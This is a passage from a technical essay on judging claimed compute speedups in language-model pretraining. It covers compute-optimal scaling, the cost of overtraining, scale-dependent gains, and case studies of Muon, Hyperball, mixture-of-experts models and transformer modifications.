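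The decline in Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters could have a similar cause. At 1 times the Chinchilla ratio, the published sweeps list 20 runs for AdamW, two for Muon and one for Soap. Soap's only run ended at a loss of 2.940, compared with AdamW's 2.905, although Soap was ahead of AdamW at every longer training length. That suggests poor settings or a faulty run. Some of the decline in Muon's speedup from 1.4 to 1.1 may therefore be due to AdamW being better tuned, which would help reconcile the decline with the steadier gains in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*.

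## Choosing model size and training length for both sides

Even with finished schedules and careful tuning, researchers must still choose how to divide the compute between a larger model and more training text. A poor division raises the loss, just as a poor learning rate does. If only the baseline has a poor division, the comparison overstates the new method's gain.

### The compute-optimal split

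Training compute is roughly 6ND, so with a fixed budget, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on 1% fewer tokens. In the scaling law, this lowers the size term A/N^α by about α percent of its value and raises the data term B/D^β by about β percent of its value. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) gives the best size and training length for any budget C:

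N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

With the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, G is 0.12 and the exponents are 0.513 and 0.487. Size and data should therefore grow at almost the same rate as compute increases. Their ratio falls only from about 23 tokens per parameter at 3 × 10^19 FLOP to about 19 at 3 × 10^23, which is why the rule of thumb is 20.

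### Rebalancing GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. For those values, the refitted law gives a size term of 0.059 and a data term of 0.132. The two terms would be nearly equal at the optimum, so GPT-3 was too large for the amount of its training data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute in FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
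| GPT-3-like baseline | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 2.009 |
| Rebalanced, same loss | 41 billion | 777 billion | 1.92 × 10^23 | 2.009 |
| Rebalanced, same compute | 53 billion | 990 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.992 |

The smaller model reaches the baseline's loss with 1.64 times less compute. A paper could therefore report a speedup of 1.6 for a new optimizer that has no effect, if it tested the optimizer on the 41-billion-parameter model and compared the result with the GPT-3-like baseline.

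The size of the false speedup depends on how the baseline catches up. If the researchers instead keep the baseline at 175 billion parameters and train it for longer, it needs 429 billion tokens to reach 1.992, which gives a speedup of 1.43. This speedup is lower because the extra tokens also move the baseline towards a better balance between model size and training length.

The field rebalanced model size and training length in this way after 2022, when the Chinchilla study replaced the 2020 scaling law, which had recommended larger models and less text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that the switch improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical training compute for a notable model in 2023. They used the rounded coefficients printed in the Chinchilla paper. The same calculation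 with the refitted coefficients gives about 2.4. Both figures assume that developers had been following the 2020 law, but Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear which approach many developers used.

### How well anyone knows the optimum

The GPT-3 example is also sensitive to the coefficients. The original Chinchilla fit, even unrounded, gives a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.64. Under that fit, the optimal ratio for a model on Chinchilla's scale is about 70 tokens per parameter, although the Chinchilla team trained the model at 20 and its two other estimation methods supported that ratio.

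Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The same mistake produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. An interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team had a little over 400.

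Their corrected fit agrees with the 20-to-1 rule, but at 10^26 FLOP it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recounts Chinchilla's parameters and finds that the ratio stays at about 20. It also distorts the counts on purpose. Multiplying them all by a constant changes the optimal ratio but keeps it the same at every budget, while adding a constant makes the ratio vary with the budget. Including or leaving out the embedding parameters, which make up a large share of small models, has roughly the same effect as adding a constant.

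#### Finding the optimum by experiment

A team with its own data and architecture can look for the optimum directly with isoFLOP curves, a method from the Chinchilla study:

1. Fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows.
2. Plot final loss against the logarithm of model size. The points form a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones run out of budget before seeing enough text.
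3. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size.
4. Repeat at other budgets and fit a power law through the lowest points.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that fitting a parabola can misplace the optimal model size even with noise-free data. The loss curve isn't a true parabola, and unless the exponents α and β are equal, the fitted minimum lands slightly to one side of the true one. With the published Chinchilla coefficients, the error is 0.3% if the model sizes range from half to twice the optimum, and 4.1% if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum.

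The errors were larger on real training runs. Czech and colleagues read the isoFLOP points for Llama 3 off Meta's published graph and extrapolated to the budget of the largest model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the whole scaling law. Following that recommendation would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Most of the difference between the two methods disappeared after they discarded curves that were badly centred or nearly flat.

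A waste of 6.5% amounts to a false speedup of 1.07, which is small compared with the GPT-3 example but about as large as the optimizer gains now in dispute. Extrapolating the Chinchilla runs to Chinchilla's budget gives a waste of 37.9% before the filtering and 12.5% after, equivalent to false speedups of 1.6 and 1.14.

For a speedup claim, it is usually enough to find each method's best model size at one compute budget. Training each method at half, once and twice the planned size at that budget shows whether the planned size is near the optimum. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) uses both isoFLOP curves and direct fits to compare architectures, and adds that a reliable direct fit needs runs away from the optimum as well as at it.

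### What a wrong split costs

The scaling law also gives the price of missing the optimum. Let r be a model's tokens per parameter divided by the optimal ratio for the same budget. Compared with the optimal model, it has √r times the tokens and 1/√r times the parameters, so its size term is r^(α/2) times as large and its data term r^(-β/2) times. Adding the terms and converting the result into compute gives

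waste factor = [(βr^(α/2) + αr^(-β/2))/(α + β)]^((α+β)/(αβ))

The waste factor is the compute the model used, divided by the compute needed to reach the same loss with the optimal split between model size and training length. It doesn't depend on the budget or on the floor E.

An additive law may not suit models far from the optimum. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted a law in which whichever of size and data is scarcer dominates the loss, using models trained on 12.5 to 1,600 tokens per parameter. An additive law's error was about three times larger. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a coupled law extrapolates better than Chinchilla's additive law in most but not all tests. The table applies the same calculation to both kinds of law.

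| Tokens per parameter, relative to the optimum | Waste factor, law of Besiroglu and colleagues | Waste factor, law of Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.59 | 1.78 |
| One quarter | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Half | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 2 times | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 4 times | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| 10 times | 1.58 | 1.74 |
| 50 times | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Being off by a factor of 2 therefore hardly matters unless the claimed gain is only a few percent. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the optimum is constant in bytes per parameter, not in tokens, so the optimal number of tokens per parameter depends on the tokenizer. If 20 tokens of four bytes each are optimal, a tokenizer that averages five bytes should get 16 tokens per parameter. Using 20 anyway wastes well under 1%. A model that reads single bytes should get 80, and giving it 20 would waste about 19%.

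### Models that developers overtrain on purpose

Most released models are far from the optimum. Huang and colleagues collected the parameter and token counts of 257 base models. Among conventional models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. The largest models are often closer to the optimum, according to Czech and colleagues.

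Sources sometimes confuse a model's ratio of training tokens to parameters with that ratio divided by the recommended one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 2 trillion tokens for 7 billion parameters is about 290 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the recommended ratio. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) correctly gives the multiples as 44 for Gemma 2 9B and 93 for Llama 3 8B.

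Developers overtrain because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the refitted law, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 645 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.31 × 10^23 FLOP, 5.5 times less. But it would need about four times as much compute per token to run. At two operations per parameter per token, the 8-billion-parameter model's savings match its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, which a popular model can easily process.

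A claim to match such a model with fewer FLOPs has to be corrected for this. Suppose a new method produces a 34-billion-parameter model that matches Llama 3 8B using 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The raw speedup is 7.2/1.2 = 6.0. An optimally split model trained by the old method would need 1.31 × 10^23 FLOP, so the method itself accounts for 1.31/1.2, or 1.09. In general,

corrected speedup = raw speedup × (waste factor of the new model / waste factor of the reference model)

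If the new model and the reference are equally overtrained, their correction factors cancel and the raw speedup needs no adjustment. If only the new model is overtrained, the correction raises the speedup.

The 5.5 figure is rough because Llama 3 used different text and a different tokenizer from the Chinchilla runs, and its ratio lies far outside the range where the law was fitted. The two laws in the table already differ by about a quarter at 50 times the optimum. A claim that one model "matches" another also usually refers to benchmark scores, which the law doesn't predict. The correction is good enough to show that a sixfold claim is mostly due to the choice of reference model, but not to establish a remaining gain of 9%. Establishing that gain requires training a baseline, either at its own optimum or at the same size as the new model.

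### Comparisons at one token budget

Many papers avoid the problem by training both methods at the same size on the same number of tokens. The result then holds for that ratio of tokens to parameters and can reverse at another. At 2 tokens per parameter, for example, decaying the learning rate to zero did worse than decaying it to 10% of its peak, but at 20 it did better.

Huang and colleagues give a clearer case with latent feedback, a method that feeds the model's top-layer state for each token into its input for the next. Because of extra forward passes, training takes about 1.2 times as much compute per token as it does for an ordinary transformer. The researchers tuned both separately at every model size and amount of text. The table gives the losses for 134-million-parameter models at equal compute, enough for the transformer to read its text once.

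| Available tokens per parameter | Transformer | Latent feedback | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 2.693 | 2.720 | below 1 |
| 50 | 2.528 | 2.534 | below 1 |
| 100 | 2.469 | 2.467 | 1.02 |
| 200 | 2.423 | 2.413 | 1.22 |
| 400 | 2.389 | 2.374 | 1.45 |

The method would fail a test at the Chinchilla ratio, but at 400 tokens per parameter it would look better than any optimizer in the retest by Wen and colleagues.

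Latent feedback gives a speedup only when the baseline transformer's size is held fixed. It works much like extra parameters. In the fitted law, it lowers loss as much as making the transformer 1.10 to 1.19 times as large, which helps most when the model is small for its data. But it uses as much training compute as a transformer 1.20 to 1.27 times as large. Huang and colleagues used their law to predict the loss of a larger transformer trained with the same compute, and it was 0.006 to 0.012 lower than latent feedback's in every setting they had fitted.

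Fixed-size comparisons also inflate speedups in the overtrained range because the baseline's loss curve is flat there. For the 520-million-parameter example, a gap of 0.03 nats corresponds to a speedup of 1.2 at the Chinchilla ratio and 1.5 at 8 times that ratio. If the new method lowers the loss floor even slightly, the speedup eventually becomes infinite. The law of Huang and colleagues predicts this for a 271-million-parameter model at 16,000 tokens per parameter, where the transformer could never catch up even though the predicted difference in loss is 0.03.

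### Architectures with different optima

A shared ratio is especially misleading when the two architectures need different ratios. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks (the experts), so only the active parameters process it. Using all the parameters in 6ND would overstate the compute many times over. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) therefore multiplies the number of tokens by the training FLOPs used per token.

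In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the optimal split of compute between model size and training tokens, both for mixture-of-experts models and for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. At 10^22 FLOP, their formulas give 180 billion tokens for the dense model and 323 billion for the mixture of experts, which does 44% less arithmetic per token. That is roughly 20 tokens per parameter for the dense model and 60 per active parameter for the mixture of experts. If both train at 20, the mixture of experts gets a third of its optimal ratio, and the waste formula gives a waste of about 11%, assuming its exponents resemble those of a dense model.

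This kind of mismatch once led to a wrong prediction. A 2022 study by Clark and others trained every model on 130 billion tokens and concluded that dense models would overtake mixtures of experts as both grew. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) point out that training on a fixed number of tokens leaves larger models increasingly undertrained. They fitted scaling laws in which both training length and expert size vary. With both chosen optimally, the advantage of mixtures of experts grew with the compute budget, from a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP to more than 40 at 10^25.

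The reversal is more believable than the factor of 40. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with at most 3.7 billion parameters on at most 130 billion tokens, so 10^25 FLOP is thousands of times more compute than any of their runs used.

Tian and colleagues tested their claim by training a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The mixture of experts ended with a slightly lower training loss and slightly better benchmark scores, using less than a seventh of the compute. By their formulas, the dense model had about 3 times its optimal number of tokens and the mixture of experts more than 4 times. The dense baseline was therefore less overtrained, so the shared token count probably didn't create the gain. But it does mean that the sevenfold figure describes overtrained models,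 whereas they define their measure for compute-optimal ones.

### When the optimum is the wrong place to compare

The compute-optimal split answers a narrow question: how to reach the lowest loss with a given amount of training compute. Someone who will run the model heavily has to minimise training and running costs together. If the model will process T tokens after training, the total is about 6ND + 2NT, and the condition for the best split becomes

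αA/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) × βB/D^β

With T at zero this is the earlier condition, and a larger T favours a smaller model with more training. Under the refitted law, Llama 3 8B's split between model size and training length would be optimal for about 190 trillion tokens of use, though that number depends on the same long extrapolation as the 5.5. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* extends the argument to models that answer each question many times and keep the best attempt. The repeated attempts increase the compute needed to run the model, which moves the optimum further towards small, overtrained models.

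A comparison at 20 tokens per parameter would mislead a developer of such models. Both methods should be tested at the model size the developer plans to deploy and close to the planned training length. Latent feedback is a real gain in that setting, because it generates each token with about as much compute as an ordinary transformer of the same size, while the larger transformer that beats it on training compute needs more compute per token. A paper can fairly report this gain if it states the fixed size along with the speedup.

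Scarce data is another reason to depart from the compute optimum. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) notes that the supply of useful text limits how far overtraining can go. Qwen2-0.5B used 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the compute-optimal number. If text is the limit, the comparison should count the unique tokens each method needs, and this can rank the methods differently than compute does. With 778 million parameters and 50 tokens per parameter, latent feedback reached the transformer's loss with 20% less text when both trained on their text only once. At equal compute, latent feedback had a slightly higher loss than the transformer.

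## Testing whether the gain holds at larger scale

Most comparisons use small models because tuning them and repeating the runs takes less compute. Teams usually use the results to make decisions about runs with hundreds or thousands of times more compute. Even a perfectly measured speedup at the small scale may grow, shrink or reverse at the larger one.

### Constant-factor gains and slope gains

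On logarithmic axes, reducible loss falls along a nearly straight line as compute grows. A new method can shift that line sideways, which gives the same speedup at every budget and is called a constant-factor gain. It can also change the slope. If the line becomes steeper, the speedup grows with compute, which is called a slope gain, but if it becomes flatter, the speedup shrinks and eventually drops below 1.

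If the reducible loss falls as C^(-a) for the baseline and C^(-b) for the new method, and m₀ is the speedup at a budget C₀, the speedup at budget C is

m(C) = m₀ × (C/C₀)^(b/a − 1)

This example compares two hypothetical methods with a baseline that follows the refitted Chinchilla law, with an exponent of 0.178. All models train on 20 tokens per parameter. The flatter method has an exponent of 0.170 and starts with a speedup of 1.3 over the baseline. The steeper method has an exponent of 0.186 and initially needs 1.3 times the baseline's compute.

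| Parameters | Baseline loss | Flatter method, loss | Speedup | Steeper method, loss | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.438 | 3.364 | 1.30 | 3.516 | 0.77 |
| 1 billion | 2.531 | 2.524 | 1.06 | 2.538 | 0.95 |
| 10 billion | 2.132 | 2.140 | 0.86 | 2.123 | 1.16 |

Both methods cross the baseline at about 1.9 billion parameters, even though their scaling exponents differ from the baseline's by less than 5%. A team that tested only at 100 million parameters would choose the wrong method for models larger than about 1.9 billion.

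A shrinking loss gap doesn't by itself show that a gain is fading, because the gap also shrinks when the speedup is constant. Plotting the speedup against compute shows whether the gain holds.

Some gains do not rise or fall steadily with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to Chinchilla's split gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula behind this estimate gives a gain of about 2.6-fold at 10^16 FLOP, but only 1.0-fold at 10^19. Anyone who had tested the change between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP would have measured a gain of 1.2-fold at most and might well have dropped it.

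### From LSTMs to transformers

The best-documented slope gain comes from using a transformer instead of an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues found it while investigating which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began by removing these inventions one at a time from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they tried at least three learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

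| Change | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each layer rather than its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two activation functions | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Because the gains overlap, multiplying the individual figures overstates the total. Their product, including the step from the LSTM, is 21.7, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Even after including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers, the total gain at this scale stays below a factor of 100.

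Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four of the newer components reverted. Based on the single ablations, those four should have given a gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. Part of the shortfall arises because the 1.33 is the distance between two fitted scaling curves. Individual training runs gave 2.7, which seems the fairer comparison with ablations of single runs. The rest of the shortfall probably arises because removing one component from a recipe developed around it does extra damage.

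Since small-scale gains explained so little, the researchers trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9. The remaining reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. AdamW and plain gradient descent had nearly the same slope, so the optimizer appeared to give a constant-factor gain, as did the newer transformer components combined.

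By the formula above, exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 mean that the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. On the fitted curves, the speedup is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. The curves would meet at around 10^13 FLOP if extended to lower compute, and below that point the LSTM would be the better choice.

Extended upwards to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, they give the following total:

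- 352 for replacing the LSTM with a transformer sized by the 2020 scaling law
- 3.7 for switching to Chinchilla's split
- 2.6 for everything with a constant factor, of which a factor of 2 is an estimate from the literature for mixtures of experts

The product is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions would give a product of only about 20.

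The slope difference is much better supported than the total gain of 3,360. The largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the total is extrapolated to more than 60,000 times that compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain across that range, so that conclusion is more robust than the total.

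Tuning is another weak point. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they concede that extensive hyperparameter sweeps at every model size might improve the LSTM's scaling slope. All their models also used a context of 128 tokens, which is very short by current standards.

#### How the baseline changes the trend

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods but are trained with more compute each year. Their speedup over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their speedup over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, which implies no progress. A company could therefore truthfully report rapid annual efficiency gains over a fixed old baseline without improving its methods.

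### Two sizes of nanoGPT

Sanderson and colleagues call a technique compute-independent if it helps about equally at all scales. The techniques they class as compute-dependent include the transformer, mixtures of experts and two more efficient forms of attention. To test the classification, they trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and counted the steps each technique needed to match the baseline.

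| Technique | Their class | Speedup at 50 million | Speedup at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation to suit the GPU's memory. It saved almost no steps but cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Multi-query attention shares some of the attention data to save memory when the model runs, and sparse attention connects each token to only some of the earlier ones.

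The two attention variants behaved as the classification predicts. The "independent" techniques fit it less well because their combined speedup nearly halved when the model doubled in size. If that decline continued at the same rate, the combination would start to do harm at about 220 million parameters, yet developers use rotary encoding and normalisation in far larger models. Two neighbouring sizes can't establish a trend. The experiment also changed relative training length along with size, because the fixed number of steps gave the larger model fewer than half as many tokens per parameter.

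The published results are also inconsistent. Sparse attention ended at a loss of 3.418 on the larger model, well below the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, sparse attention's speedup should be above 1, but the table gives 0.96. Multi-query attention shows a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The compute-dependent techniques may therefore have already overtaken the baseline, but we would need the training curves to determine whether they did.

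### Modifications that stayed behind

A large training run differs from a paper's experiments in code as well as scale. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of published transformer modifications in one Google codebase. With a few exceptions, they trained each with about the same parameter count and compute as a 223-million-parameter baseline. Most of the modifications gave no meaningful improvement.

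The techniques that helped were mainly small changes, such as a new activation function, or changes that added parameters or slowed each step. Several other helpful techniques had been developed in the same codebase that the team used for the test. The team wrote to the creators of 12 techniques to check for errors in its reimplementations. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

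They kept the hyperparameters fixed, arguing that a useful improvement shouldn't need special settings, but this favours the baseline. They also tried 25 configurations of one failed design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still short of the baseline's 2.182, and only two of the 25 beat the original settings. Tuning therefore closed more than half of the gap in the one case they checked, which leaves some doubt about the results for the other designs. A study at one model size would also miss any modification that helps only in larger models.

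Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications (their count of 20 includes the baseline) and added a second model size. At 1.2 billion parameters, two modifications beat the baseline by a strict statistical test. One of them, HybridNorm, moves some of the normalisation steps. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds.

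This kind of instability can make a gain disappear, and no fitted curve would predict it. Tuning may still fix it, since Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate and didn't tune any of them.

All the modifications that finished at 3 billion parameters had effects in the same direction as at the smaller size, but the ranking of the helpful ones changed. I would expect much of that change from chance alone, because most of the helpful ones were within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other at the smaller size.

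Rankings of whole architectures can change with scale even without measurement error. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one differed from scale to scale.

### Muon, the contested case

Muon is the clearest current example of a method whose speedup at scale is in dispute. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, which reports about twice the computational efficiency of AdamW. Moonshot added weight decay to the original optimizer and rescaled the update for each matrix.

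*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* reports that Muon needs 0.519 times AdamW's FLOPs to reach the same loss, a speedup of 1.93. This figure comes from compute-optimal runs between about 0.1 and 10 petaFLOP/s-days, or roughly 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. One ratio describes the whole range, so the claimed gain is a constant factor. The paper also includes a graph of benchmark score against training compute, in which Moonlight, a Muon-trained model with 16 billion parameters, is ahead of other companies' models. Those models also differ in data and architecture, so the graph can't show how much the optimizer contributed.

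Wen and colleagues later retested Muon with budgets from about 2 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly the same range as Moonshot's, and found that its speedup fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew. Scale therefore can't explain why Moonshot found a speedup of 2 and Wen and colleagues found at most 1.4. The baselines more likely explain the difference, because Moonshot's AdamW runs used low learning rates and partly incomplete learning rate decay.

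Whether the gain shrinks is a separate question, and here the evidence conflicts:

- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds nearly identical exponents for AdamW, Muon and a variant called MuonMD. Muon's speedup is 1.55 (95% interval 1.49 to 1.63) and MuonMD's 2.01. The fit has no loss floor and leaves out the heavily undertrained run of an 810-million-parameter model, and the interval reflects scatter among the remaining points, not errors in tuning.
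- *NorMuon* (2025) reports that its refinement of Muon gains with size. The team trained ordinary Muon for longer until it matched, which took 6% more steps at 124 million parameters and 15% more at 350 million. That is a good way to measure a speedup, but two sizes are too few for a trend.
- *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) finds a steeper slope for Muon as training data grows, using one model size of about 100 million parameters and a constant learning rate. The comparison is with plain gradient descent, so it doesn't bear directly on AdamW.

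For scaled weight decay, another change to Muon, the share of the gain that survived tuning also rose with size in Xin's small models.

#### Hyperball

In June 2026, some of the researchers who ran the critical retest proposed a remedy in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the observation that modern transformers normalise the signals between layers, so multiplying a weight matrix by a constant barely changes the model's output, and only the matrix's direction matters. How far an update turns the matrix depends on the update's size relative to the matrix's.

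Weight decay controls this ratio indirectly. Updates make the matrix grow and decay shrinks it, until the two effects balance. In the simplified theory, the matrix's size at balance is proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, and how fast its direction changes depends mainly on the product ηλ. Two AdamW runs with the same product, one with twice the learning rate and half the decay, had nearly the same loss, although some of the weight matrices ended up about twice as large in one run.

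Hyperball drops weight decay for these matrices and sets both sizes directly. With R as the initial size of the matrix W and u as the update from any optimizer, each step is

W_new = R × normalise(W − ηR × normalise(u))

where "normalise" scales a matrix to size 1. The learning rate now sets the turning speed by itself. As models went from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay.

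At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay is only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, and its speedup grew with training length. The paper's abstract describes this as a gain over "weight decay baselines", but the calculation uses AdamW's scaling law. Muon with Hyperball is about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as Muon with weight decay.

The change did almost nothing for Muon on a small model. In a speedrun track that counts steps, Muon took 3,325 steps with or without it and finished at practically the same loss. If the benefit appears only in larger or longer runs, a plausible reason is that Muon's weight decay settings get further from their best values as models grow. Part of the decline in the earlier retest would then come from poor tuning. There was already reason to suspect this because the sweeps at 1.2 billion parameters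 tried few settings for Muon.

The largest test used 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, and Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 nats below AdamW's. At this scale, the refitted Chinchilla law converts that gap to a speedup of about 2, far more than the 1.2 to 1.3 at 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers chose the settings of both runs by hand, so an under-tuned AdamW seems a more likely explanation than a sudden jump in the gain, though the law was fitted to different text and the conversion is rough. I would count the 8-billion-parameter run as evidence that the method trains stably at that size, but not as a reliable measure of its speedup.

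These researchers know how to tune AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters they compare against the same kind of baseline that had shrunk the gains other groups claimed. But they are evaluating their own method, and no other group has yet retested it as strictly.

*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that three companies used Muon to train the very large models Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. This is good evidence that Muon works at that scale and that the companies expected it to be worthwhile. It doesn't show how large the gain is, because companies rarely train a flagship model a second time with AdamW for comparison.

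### Building a scaling ladder

A scaling ladder is the practical way to find out which kind of gain a method has. The small rungs take very little compute. If training tokens grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so one run with 1 billion parameters uses about as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,000 runs with 4 million.

The small models in a scaling ladder are also the hardest to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters on randomly drawn hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the draws came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. The chance that four draws include at least one such result is therefore 73% for the larger model but only 28% for the smaller, which needs 16 draws to reach 73%. Even this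 standard is loose, because 0.1 bits per character is many times the difference in loss between good optimizers.

They then fitted scaling laws to the best of 4, 16, 64 or 256 draws per size. With 4 there was no recognisable law, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and only 256 gave an accurate one. How they counted parameters mattered far less. Decaying the learning rate cut the squared prediction error by 98%. A team that starts from known good settings and searches systematically should need far fewer than 256 runs, but testing only a handful at the smallest size is risky.

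Uneven tuning can also make a constant speedup appear to change with scale. If the baseline is under-tuned at every size, small models suffer more, so the new method's apparent gain is largest there and shrinks as the models grow. If the new method is under-tuned instead, it looks bad at small sizes and seems to catch up at larger ones. It is worth checking how well the smallest models were tuned before believing either trend.

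A workable ladder looks like this:

1. Pick at least three sizes, well apart, for example 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the third is the first real test. Fitting a loss floor as well takes one more size.
2. Give both methods the same rule for training length, or each its own optimum, and let every run finish its decay.
3. Tune both methods at each size and put most of the runs at the bottom.
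4. Convert each loss gap into a speedup, with one shared floor. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reads its compute multipliers only between measured points. For the largest size, that means training the baseline for longer or one size up.
5. Predict the speedup at the largest size from the smaller ones before running it.

With these three sizes, the flatter method from the first table would be easy to detect. Its speedup would fall from 1.30 to 1.15 at 400 million parameters, where its loss gap would be 0.024 nats, compared with 0.045 for a constant speedup of 1.3.

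### How far to extrapolate

Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws fitted on models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the losses of models up to about ten times that size. For larger models, the predictions depended mostly on the fitted loss floor, which varied greatly between independent samples of 128 runs per size.

Their main example of how this affects a comparison is whether a transformer should normalise before each layer (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm), a question the field took about three years to settle in favour of pre-norm. They trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters in over 1,500 runs, which together used about as much compute as five runs with 1 billion parameters. Pre-norm was ahead within the tested range. The fitted curves put post-norm ahead at some larger size when each design had its own floor, but kept pre-norm ahead when both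 shared one.

The shared fit is more believable because both designs predicted the same text. Lourie and colleagues also gave weight to post-norm being harder to tune at every size, which is a sensible tiebreaker when the curves are inconclusive.

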